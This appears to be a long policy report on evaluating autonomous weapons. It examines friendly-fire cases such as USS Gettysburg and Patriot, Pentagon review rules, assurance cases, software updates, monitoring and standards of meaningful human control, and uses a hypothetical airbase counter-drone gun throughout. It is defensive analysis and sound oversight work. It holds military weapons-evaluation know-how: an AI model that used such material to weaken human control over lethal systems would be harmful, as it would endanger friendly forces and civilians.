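The display made the mistake easier to make because the ship's large screens did not show altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare successive readings on a small screen. An evaluator who tested only the accuracy of the tracking would have passed the system. A better test would put the crew in a simulated gunboat battle, send a climbing airliner towards them, then blank the screens and ask whether it was climbing or descending.

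*Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the Vincennes and Patriot accidents partly to flaws in buying and developing software. It also discusses the destroyer USS John McCain, which hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. The sailors had unintentionally moved the steering to another console and believed they had lost it altogether. The handover between two people failed even though the system had carried out their commands.

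### USS Gettysburg

Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of one jet ejected before a missile hit it. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier's strike group, which Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked with drones and cruise missiles that night.

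Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the sequence from the Navy's 152-page investigation. Link 16, the data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had failed for about three hours that evening, and the ship's IFF equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Observers on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown". According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know that the IFF was faulty. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that part of the ship's radar coverage was off until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land safely. The crew then misidentified the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles, and the captain decided to fire.

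The captain made that decision, so the weapon did not fire by itself. Scharre calls human approval of each attack a "natural fail-safe". But on Gettysburg, the second missile followed the first within about a minute, because nobody had yet corrected the false picture that had led to the first shot. The approval step may still have limited the damage, since the ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

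The admiral's staff could also have stopped the shots. A strike group normally works by "command by negation", in which the officer running air defence acts freely unless the staff objects. The staff therefore supervised the cruiser much as the airbase operator supervises the gun. At 11.25 pm the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The staff's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both missiles by 11.26, so even a quick order might have helped only the second jet.

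The investigation found that the people on watch had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). It called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025).

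Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, put more of the blame on software. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the Navy released its findings, he described three kinds of identification message that kept getting stuck in the combat system. In his account, one operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report never got through. Eyer relied on unnamed sources, so the details are uncertain. But Navy officials later told The War Zone that a software fault affecting IFF extended well beyond the cruisers, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

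Eyer called the shootdown "inevitable" given these faults, while the Navy called it preventable. The Navy's position is stronger, because the jets' own crew could see the missile coming and people on other radios had begun to realise the mistake. Even Eyer thinks a spoken warning to the captain might have averted it. But the software faults made that warning necessary, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident only to poor joint training, weak backup among the crew and a lack of cohesion. Anyone who read only that summary would have no reason to test the IFF software.

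Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. In a joint trial, testers could have started with the IFF already faulty, changed the watch halfway through, and then had friendly jets return during a raid. They would have learned whether the incoming operators knew about the fault and whether anyone could warn the captain in time. An evaluator could test the airbase gun in much the same way by freezing the helicopter's transponder signal an hour before the operators change over.

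### The drone boats

In July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another autonomous boat hit the stalled boat's side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. Weeks earlier, in a separate test, a support boat was towing an autonomous boat when the towed boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, and others rescued him.

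A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier. This account comes from one anonymous source, so the cause is less certain than in the other cases. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit afterwards paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, but the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause.

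Both accidents raise questions that apply to armed systems, although neither boat was attacking anything. A towed boat should not be able to start its own engine, whatever its software commands. Testers can check this cheaply by sending it a command to accelerate while it is tied to a dock with the propeller disconnected. They can also deliberately stall one boat to see whether the others stop and, if they don't, how long a person takes to stop them. When one company supplies the boat and another supplies the software, each may have tested its own part successfully, so someone has to be responsible for testing the connection between the two.

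### What accidents cannot show

Accidents show how a failure can happen, but rarely how often. Suppose the airbase learns of two wrongful engagements over several years. If the gun made only those two mistakes, the operators caught none, but if it made 200, they caught 99%. The accident reports would look the same in both cases, because an operator who vetoes a bad attack usually has no reason to file a report. The Gettysburg investigators recorded the third F/A-18, which the ship did not fire at, because they were already examining the other two.

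Studies of accidents have the same gap. *Meaning-less Human Control*, which examines the role of operators in air defence, uses only case studies in which aircraft were shot down. Such cases help show what can go wrong, but an estimate of operator reliability based on them would be much too low. Hawley mentions reports of close calls with Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War, but these were anecdotal. To measure how often its operators catch errors, an armed force has to log vetoes and near misses as carefully as losses.

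People also mistakenly attack their own side without automated weapons. In April 1994 two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, after misidentifying them by eye. In 2003 an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system. A fair comparison would need the error rates of automated and manual weapons in similar conditions, and none of these inquiries provides them. The accidents therefore cannot show whether Patriot's automatic mode killed more people than it saved, especially as it also stopped ballistic missiles that might have killed many soldiers.

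An inquiry also usually cannot measure how much each cause contributed. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to identify the exact causes of the Patriot incidents, and its full report is secret. The Navy blacked out many of its conclusions about Gettysburg. An evaluator can still test for the causes below without knowing which mattered most.

| Cause | Where it appeared | A test that could reveal it |
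|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | Patriot labelled a descending Tornado as a missile and reported interference as another | Fly friendly aircraft on their usual routes with IFF off, and insert false tracks |
| Too little time | The Tornado battery had about a minute; Gettysburg's second shot followed within about a minute of the first | Time the whole intervention, including any call to someone who has the missing information |
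| Misplaced trust | Patriot crews trusted the classification; Gettysburg's watch assumed that the IFF worked | Seed errors in which the screen looks normal and is wrong |
| Unclear mode | An order to make Patriot launchers ready also made them fire | Before each change of setting, ask operators what the weapon will do next, then compare |
| Lost communication | The Tornado battery lacked its own link to headquarters; Gettysburg had repeated Link 16 failures | Cut or freeze each link in turn during a raid and across a change of watch |
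| Misread data | The Vincennes crew reported a climbing airliner as descending | Blank the screens during a simulated battle and ask what each aircraft was doing |

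## Deciding on approval and keeping it valid after changes

By the time a weapon reaches an approving official, most of the trials are over and the evidence is in written reports. The official has to decide whether this evidence justifies developing or fielding the weapon, and for which uses. The decision also has to cover later changes in the weapon, the enemy and the crews.

### What American reviewers must verify

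For weapons that need senior review, the Department of Defense lists seven points that reviewers must verify before formal development and seven before fielding. In the first review they mostly look at designs and plans, and in the second they look at what engineers have built and testers have demonstrated.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding | Concerns the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
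| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, interface, tactics and training let them exercise it | Yes |
| Limits on an engagement | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or breaks off or gets operator input | No separate point | Partly |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use account for them | No separate point | Partly |
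| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards and a monitoring regime are in place | Partly, since failures include human error |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have covered those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly | Partly |
| Training and tactics | No separate point | They are adequate, and crews use them | Yes |
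| Interface | No separate point | Trained operators can readily understand it and switch functions on and off | Yes |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | The weapon's use of AI will follow them | Partly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review | Partly |

Three of the seven points before fielding are directly about the operator, but none requires anyone to measure how often operators catch the weapon's errors. A programme could "demonstrate" human judgement by testing operators on 80 seeded errors during night watches, or by having an engineer press the stop button once in front of visitors, so the reviewers should ask which method it used.

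The directive also sets no minimum thresholds for risk or reliability, though it requires the under secretary for research to oversee work on them. Testing has to meet a "sufficient" standard, given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so the reviewers should expect stronger evidence for the hunting munition than for a device that stalls engines.

The airbase gun is exempt from senior review, but an official approving it through the ordinary route could still use the fielding list as a checklist and add the limits on time and area from the earlier list.

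Such lists can also help a weapon get approved. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the 2023 text was meant to give commanders and project managers a green light, because they could now see which criteria they had to meet.

### Skipping senior review when the need is urgent

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who conduct the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive them. The deputy secretary can waive either review or both. The directive does not define urgency, set an end date for a waiver or require anyone to announce it.

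The waiver covers only the senior review. Other parts of the directive require testing the weapon, reviewing its legality and certifying its operators' training, so an urgent need does not explain why any of these steps is missing.

The Pentagon has disclosed little about reviews since its 2019 statement that no weapon had needed one, and it does not appear to have published a count of waivers. Members of Congress, who receive a yearly report on approvals, could ask how many weapons entered review, how many the reviewers refused and how many skipped review.

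### An assurance case for the airbase gun

An assurance case sets out claims about a system, the evidence for each claim and the argument that links them. Its main advantage over a collection of test reports is that critics can see which step to challenge.

Suppose the base commander will accept no more than one wrongful attack on a friendly aircraft every two years. At 20 friendly flights a day, that is one in 14,600 flights. The programme office offers this case:

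| Claim | Evidence | Figure in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The gun rarely classifies a friendly aircraft as hostile | No errors in 6,000 friendly flights with the trigger disconnected | At most 1 error in 2,000 flights |
| Operators veto most of those errors | They handled 56 of 80 seeded errors correctly | They miss at most 4 in 10 |
| A monitor that blocks fire at anything longer than four metres stops most of the rest | Simulated flights past the gun | It lets through at most 1 in 3 |

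Multiplying the three figures gives 1/2,000 × 4/10 × 1/3, or one wrongful attack in 15,000 flights, just inside the commander's limit.

The margin is very thin. If the 80 seeded errors came from only eight operators, the true miss rate could be about 44%, because, as explained earlier, results from the same person tend to be similar. The answer would then be one in about 13,600 flights, which is over the limit.

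The weakest step is the multiplication, which assumes that the three protections fail independently. A helicopter flying straight at the gun out of a low sun is hard for the classifier to recognise. It also looks shorter than four metres, so the monitor does not block the shot, and the operator sees only a small dark shape on the screen. If all the gun's errors are of this kind, the monitor stops none of them, and the operators might miss half. The risk of a wrongful attack is then one in 4,000 flights, or about one attack every 200 days.

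The seeded errors are another weak point because they may be easier to spot than the gun's real mistakes. The testers had to take them from simulations, since the gun made no mistakes in 6,000 flights.

The official could therefore ask for more flights approaching from the direction of a low sun, or for a protection that does not depend on what the aircraft looks like, such as checking its transponder signal. The case also needs a second branch with evidence that the gun stops enough drones, because otherwise a gun that never fired would pass.

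A neat argument can also hide poor work. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case limited to safety. The official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared it had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. The official approving the airbase gun should assign someone outside the programme to look for flaws in the gun's assurance case, and give them enough time to do it.

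### Licensing one task at a time

Under task-based certification, an authority licenses a weapon for one task in stated conditions and adds tasks as the evidence grows. It resembles the way a pilot earns separate ratings for night flying or for a new type of aircraft. The airbase gun might progress through these licences:

1. Track objects and label them, with the trigger disconnected
2. Attack single drones in clear weather after the operator approves each attack
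3. Attack single drones in clear weather unless the operator vetoes
4. Attack several drones at once in clear weather unless the operator vetoes
5. Do the same in fog

The second step gives the base some protection while the gun continues to generate evidence for the third. The approach also fits the Department of Defense's principles for AI, which call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. Commanders must use weapons in ways consistent with the weapons' testing and certification, so a narrow licence would bind them.

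A weapon's licence has to state its conditions much more precisely than a pilot's, because a classifier that works at ten bases may fail at the next if the ground looks different. A pilot who has landed at ten airports can usually land at a new one.

Conditions also change in the middle of a task. If fog rolls in or a second drone appears behind the first while the gun is working under its third licence, the gun has to stop or go back to asking for approval. The operator, who was watching for mistakes, must suddenly start approving attacks. Testers should treat this handover as a task of its own.

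Crews will also be tempted to go beyond the licence. A gun with all five functions installed can fight in fog even if it isn't licensed to, and a crew under attack may well switch that function on. The authority could have the unlicensed functions locked, or name the commander who may unlock them.

In the scheme above, each licence still depends partly on what the operator does. The engineer Mary Cummings would go further and use certification in place of some human control.

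### The legal review

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty binds more than 170 states, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and India have not joined it.

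The United States reviews its weapons anyway under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 also requires a legal review when the military modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the duty to review arguably applies to every state, but the treaty binds only its members. It does not require them to publish their reviews, and few do, so outsiders can rarely check the reasoning.

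Lawyers can settle some points by reading the design, such as whether a weapon contains a poison or a type of laser banned by treaty. Autonomous weapons are harder to review because the law also prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. Lawyers need the testers' results to judge whether the hunting munition can tell a missile launcher from a lorry.

Suppose tests show that the munition mistakes one lorry in 200 for a launcher. If it examines 40 lorries during a search, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. In a desert with two lorries, the chance is about 1%. The law sets no maximum error rate, so the lawyer has to judge whether the weapon is acceptable. They may approve it for desert and refuse it for farmland. If the tests took place only in the desert, the lawyer has no error rate for farmland and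 so no good basis for approving the weapon's use there.

The review also does not determine whether each later attack is lawful. A commander who launches the munition must still consider whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. To judge this, the commander needs the same error rates and an estimate of how many lorries are in the area that day. An evaluator should therefore check that the test figures reach the commander as well as the lawyer.

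### What changed in 2026

On 5 June the White House ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 by 3 September, but it had not appeared by early December. Anyone who relies on the criteria above should check whether it has appeared since.

The order could loosen or tighten the directive. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for military AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". The present directive is stricter because it requires that the operator be able to stop a supervised weapon before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the new version used only the looser definition, a veto that usually came too late might still count as control.

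The order also calls for supplier contracts that prevent any company from disabling a military AI system, or materially changing it without the government's approval. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, this follows a dispute in which the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its Claude models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The clause benefits evaluators because a supplier that needs approval for material changes cannot quietly replace the software that testers examined.

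The Senate panel's June draft would write the current review process into law and create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. It would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request that year cut the office's funding by two thirds.

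On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from its own draft and the bill that the House passed in July. The House version has a section on alternative routes for testing and another on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones, which would probably include the airbase gun. Legislators should check that the final text keeps the committee's rules on review and operator control before relying on them.

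Some evidence suggests that programmes do not always follow the rules they already have. GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten military AI projects, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The office that manages education on the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

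Those ten projects are a small part of more than 300, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so the result does not show that 40% of weapons break the rules. The principles were also guidance from a 2021 memo, not binding instructions. But the three who did not know about monitoring are a concern, because Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime to exist before the senior reviewers approve a weapon for fielding.

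Counter-drone weapons face the most pressure. In his November memo, Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. The memo directs organisations to send their completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force, according to Vincent. It also omits the previous version's line on how officials would coordinate a fielding review. The Pentagon did not explain the change, so it is unclear whether it removed the review itself or only the review's coordinator.

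A new Autonomous Warfare Command may soon complicate responsibility further. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by October 2027 and that officials plan to discuss buying powers for it with Congress. The directive currently makes the armed services, Special Operations Command and defence agencies responsible for testing, legal review and certifying operators. If the new command buys weapons, the Pentagon will have to decide who does this work for it.

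### The case for speed and the case for caution

Hegseth has argued openly for speed. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, according to Military Times. A weapon can't protect anyone while it is delayed, and enemy drones may change before a committee next meets. In January 2026 he argued that moving too slowly on military AI endangered the country more than "imperfect alignment".

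Critics worry that a hurried approval could miss dangers. In a June letter released by his office (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego warned that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or local civilians, and that the host country might then restrict or close American bases. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and who would analyse the risk to civilians.

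Both arguments depend heavily on where the weapon is. Suppose one drone a week attacks a base and hits something unless it is stopped, and the airbase gun would stop eight in ten. During an extra month of trials, the base would take three or four hits that the gun would have prevented. If the assurance case is as weak as it looked above, using the gun during that month carries about a 15% chance of a wrongful attack on a friendly aircraft. Many commanders would accept that risk. At a base in Nebraska where the only intruders are drones filming the runway, the danger to friendly aircraft is the same, but the benefit is far smaller.

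A weapon can usually be approved for limited use first. The first base could have the gun immediately in the mode that waits for the operator's approval, then switch on the automatic mode when the evidence supports it. Waiting for the operator would work badly against a large raid, but it would be enough for one drone a week, and every friendly flight would add to the evidence. This seems the best option for this gun, provided that switching on the automatic mode requires a fresh decision.

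The November memo requires a "risk of inaction" report. An official under pressure should also add to it an estimate of the risk of approving the weapon now, so that both risks are recorded.

### Which changes reopen an approval

The Department of Defense requires a new senior review when a weapon changes so much that it falls outside what the reviewers approved. The change may be in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. The weapon then needs both approvals again, one before development and one before fielding.

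The difference has to be "substantial", which the directive does not define. If the hunting munition gets better at recognising the same launcher in the same desert, the old approval probably still holds. If engineers teach it to recognise supply lorries, it has a new target set and needs a new review. The enemy can also make an approval out of date by building convincing decoys, even though the munition has not changed.

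The list of reasons covers changes to algorithms, missions, environments, targets and countermeasures, but omits the operator. A new screen layout or a shorter training course might cut the share of errors that operators catch from 70% to 50%. An approval should therefore name the display, the training course and the number of guns per operator as conditions, and require new trials with seeded errors when any of them changes.

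Changes that do not require senior review still need testing. After a weapon's first operational test, its owners must check, as the operational test office directs, that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. They must also look for new operating states and new ways of moving between states.

The airbase gun might have four states: watching, holding fire, automatic fire and manual control. Suppose the gun used to switch from manual control to holding fire when the operator let go of the controls, but after an update it switches straight to automatic fire. Each state still works as before, but an operator who steers the turret away from a helicopter and lets go now unknowingly allows the gun to attack again. The Patriot order that readied the launchers in 2003 was dangerous for much the same reason. Under the directive, changes of this sort may require a new operational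 test of the whole weapon.

### Monitoring a weapon in service

Before a weapon is fielded, the senior reviewers must verify that a monitoring regime can identify changes in its environment, data and use. After fielding, the organisation that owns the weapon must provide monitoring that shows when the weapon needs more tests. The directive does not specify what the monitoring should count.

Counting wrongful classifications, the obvious way to monitor the weapon, gives very slow warning that its error rate has risen. Suppose the airbase gun misclassifies one friendly flight in 2,000, or about one every 100 days. If the rate triples, the base should expect three errors in the next 100 days. But an unchanged gun would have about an 8% chance of producing three or more errors in the same period, so after more than three months the base still could not be sure that anything had changed.

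Events that happen every day reveal a change sooner. If the gun normally prompts its operator twice a day, the base should see about 60 prompts in 30 days. For independent events like these, the normal spread is roughly the square root of the count, or about eight here. A month with more than 83 prompts would be more than three times that spread above normal, so somebody should investigate. The cause might be migrating geese, a dirty lens or a new enemy drone.

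A fall in the number of prompts can be worse than a rise, because it may mean that the classifier has started assigning high confidence to unfamiliar objects. The monitors should therefore also check a sample of the gun's high-confidence labels against the flight schedule and transponder records, including cases where the operator did nothing.

Operators with a way to report what they see often flag problems before those problems appear in the statistics. GAO wanted test plans to include agreements with users on how to collect that feedback. According to a GAO presentation, the Pentagon rejected only one recommendation on weapons testing, the version of this one for the Navy.

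The approval should also specify what happens when monitoring finds a problem. For the airbase gun, it could state that the automatic mode will be switched off after one attack on a friendly aircraft, or after two months of unusual prompts, and stay off until the approving official has seen an explanation. A commander is much more likely to accept that rule before the gun arrives than during a campaign.

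### When updates outrun the evidence

The 6,000 error-free flights in the assurance case all come from one version of the gun's software. If the manufacturer updates the software every month, the gun encounters only about 600 friendly flights on each version. Even with no errors, 600 flights support only a claim that the error rate is below one in 200, a limit ten times higher than the one in the case.

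The Pentagon's directive requires proof before fielding that engineers can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that new guidance on AI-assisted programming took effect in September. This guidance may increase the pace of updates. But refusing all updates would not keep the old evidence valid either, because the enemy's drones would continue to change.

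Evaluators can reuse part of the evidence by replaying the recordings of all 6,000 flights through the new version. If it labels 5,960 of them as before and 40 differently, people need to examine only those 40. If the new version labels even one helicopter hostile, the manufacturer has to explain why.

Replay has two weaknesses. The gun's software steers its camera, so the new version might have pointed it somewhere the recordings don't show. And if the manufacturer has the recordings, its engineers may train the classifier on them, and a perfect score would then prove very little. The government should therefore withhold some recordings from the manufacturer and add new ones regularly.

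The base can deal with the camera problem by running the new version on a second gun with its trigger disconnected, while the old version defends the base. Both versions would run on the same 600 flights in a month, and the logs would record every disagreement. This requires a second gun and delays each update by a month, which may be too long for a base facing a new kind of drone. An urgent correction could go in sooner if the gun again needed an operator's approval to fire until the month was over.

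Small updates can also add up to a large change that nobody approved. If each monthly update alters the labels of 1% of recorded objects, no single update looks substantial. After a year, up to 12% of the labels could differ from those the approved version assigned. Evaluators should therefore compare each new version with the approved one as well as with the previous month's.

The amount of new testing should depend on what the update affects. A new map colour affects the operator but not the classifier, so the 6,000 flights still count. A retrained classifier affects nearly everything, including the seeded errors, because the new version will make different mistakes. Under task-based certification, every licence that relies on that classifier would need review.

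An approval that covers all this might fit on one page. For the airbase gun, it would name the software version, the fastest drone and lowest visibility it covers, the display, and the operators' training course. It would list which updates the base may install after a replay and which must go back to the official. It would also expire, perhaps after a year, so that approval for the automatic mode would lapse if nobody reviewed it, instead of continuing on old evidence.

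## Judging whether the operator's control is meaningful

The airbase gun's manufacturer will probably tell legislators that a human is always in control of it. That is true if control only requires a veto button, but it may be false if the operator has to affect which aircraft the gun shoots at. The gun could meet some of the several rival standards for control and fail others.

### Four standards

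The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to the group's 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. The group started from the claims that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really have control.

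In 2016 Article 36 said that meaningful control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and users who have accurate information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings. People must also be able to judge and intervene in time, and somebody must be accountable. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) adds that states must not permit any weapon that lacks such control. The airbase gun fails the requirement for timely intervention whenever a helicopter it has misclassified approaches at 75 metres a second, because the operator has about 13 seconds to veto the attack but needs 17.

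The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask less of the operator and more of the whole system. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and that they own. This gives two conditions:

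- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The people running the base want to stop attacks and spare their own crews. If the gun holds fire on the base's helicopters in clear weather but shoots at them when they fly out of a low sun, it fails the tracking condition in the second case. The tracing condition can fail even if everyone is competent. Suppose the engineers know that the gun does badly in fog but think the commander is responsible for its use. The commander assumes that the certificate covers fog, and the operator has never seen the test results. Then nobody both knows about the problem and feels responsible for it.

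According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the UN expert group in September 2026 that people must control a weapon's effects in each attack, but that the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and missiles. A civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a day, by contrast, is a military target only while they use it, and a weapon could easily strike it after they have given it back.

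That restriction could be hard for the airbase gun to meet. A purpose-built attack drone is military by nature, but a shop-bought quadcopter filming the runway is arguably a civilian object that somebody is using for a military purpose. The gun would need to distinguish between the two or leave the decision about the quadcopter to a person.

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is the most flexible. The Congressional Research Service explains that the appropriate level can differ between weapons and situations. The standard requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. A commander who knows the gun's error rates and decides to activate it for the night may therefore meet the standard before any drone appears. The directive's separate rule on timely intervention in supervised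 weapons is stricter.

| Standard | Whose control counts | What the airbase gun would need |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Mainly the people using the weapon | An operator who understands the gun, can see enough to doubt it and can act in time |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Anyone in its design or use | Behaviour that follows the base's reasons in all the conditions of use, and a person who understands it and answers for it |
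| ICRC | The people who plan and launch the attack | Effects they can anticipate and limit, no human targets, and only objects that are military by nature |
| United States | Commanders and operators | A design, training and tactics that let them exercise appropriate judgment |

Anyone who claims that a human is in control should state which standard they are using. Judging control by these standards can also lead to a different conclusion from judging it by the weapon's class. A weapon whose operator approves 40 listed targets in a minute may count as semi-autonomous, but the operator has only 1.5 seconds for each target, which Article 36 would call nominal input. The gun's operator may have much more real control on a quiet, clear night, even though the gun is in a more autonomous class.

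### How handover can leave control in name only

The operator of a weapon controls a result only if their actions can change it. To change it for the better, they need time to act, information that could reveal a mistake, and an alternative they could reasonably choose. Handovers often happen when all three are scarce, so an operator can follow every step of the procedure and still have no influence on the result.

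Time is the easiest of the three to measure. An operator can have enough time but too little information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but almost no information that could contradict what the screen showed. The operator's alternative to letting the system continue can also be unreasonable, as when the only control is an off switch.

An evaluator can measure the operator's influence by comparing how often they veto wrong attacks and right ones:

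**Influence = share of wrong attacks vetoed − share of right attacks vetoed**

In the year described earlier, the gun begins 200 attacks on hostile drones and ten on friendly aircraft. If an operator vetoes one attack in 20 more or less at random, the log shows about ten vetoes, which looks like active supervision. But that operator vetoes about 5% of both the wrong attacks and the right ones, so the influence is about zero. The calmer operator in the earlier example vetoed 70% of the wrong attacks and 2% of the right ones, an influence of 68 percentage points. As with catch rates, evaluators should calculate influence separately for fog and for busy raids.

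In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that decades of automation in air defence have already eroded three things operators need for meaningful control: an understanding of how the system selects targets and where it is weak, an understanding of the situation around them, and the ability to scrutinise the system's choices instead of trusting them. They examined 28 automated air defence systems and several shootdowns of friendly or civilian aircraft.

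Bode and Watts also argue that states set a precedent by buying these systems one at a time. Giving an operator a few seconds and a veto came to seem normal, though states never agreed that this was enough. The American exemption for local defence shows the effect, since it lets the type of weapon that Bode and Watts criticise skip senior review. Shootdowns alone cannot show how often operators lack control, but the argument about precedent doesn't depend on that rate.

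An operator who has no influence over what a weapon does can still be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

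One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand at night with unreliable readings. They put it into a stall and never recovered. The pilots made serious mistakes, but attributing the crash only to pilot error leaves out the sudden handover to manual flying, which they had practiced little because they had flown with automation for years.

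People can also use the idea to excuse too much. Investigators of the Gettysburg shootdown found that the watch had enough information and time to prevent it, so the Navy had some grounds for holding the captain responsible. Putting other trained crews in the same situation in a simulator is one way to tell whether the operator or the system was at fault. If 10 of 20 crews make the same mistake, the fault probably lies in the display, the training or the time allowed, and punishing one operator will not fix it. If only one of the 20 does, the individual's conduct deserves a closer look.

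The prospect of blame also affects how operators behave. If the base court-martials operators for every friendly aircraft the gun hits but never for a drone that gets through, they will veto attacks whenever they feel any doubt. Evaluators therefore have to test the rules on responsibility as part of the system.

### Control before launch

Several governments say that people can exercise control before a weapon fires, by limiting where, when and at what it may shoot. In the UN talks, Israel's delegate listed system design, operational parameters, mission planning and activation as ways to exercise judgment without continuous supervision. Canada's delegate described direct and indirect control, before or during an attack.

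Much of this reply is right. A limit set in advance does not depend on anyone's reaction time, and testers can check it. Suppose 18 of the base's 20 daily helicopter flights take place between six in the morning and ten at night. If the gun needs approval to fire during those hours and may fire automatically only at night, it can shoot at a friendly aircraft without approval on two flights a day instead of 20. If the gun is no more likely to make that mistake in the dark, the commander has cut the risk by 90% without requiring the operator to react faster.

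Such limits work only if the situation stays roughly as the commander expected. If the commander sends the hunting munition to an area with 20 lorries, its earlier error rate of one lorry in 200 gives about a 10% chance of at least one mistake. If a market brings the number to 100 after launch, the risk rises to about 39%, which the commander had no chance to consider when accepting the original risk. A shorter flight would help, and so would an operator who can see the lorries arriving and call off the search.

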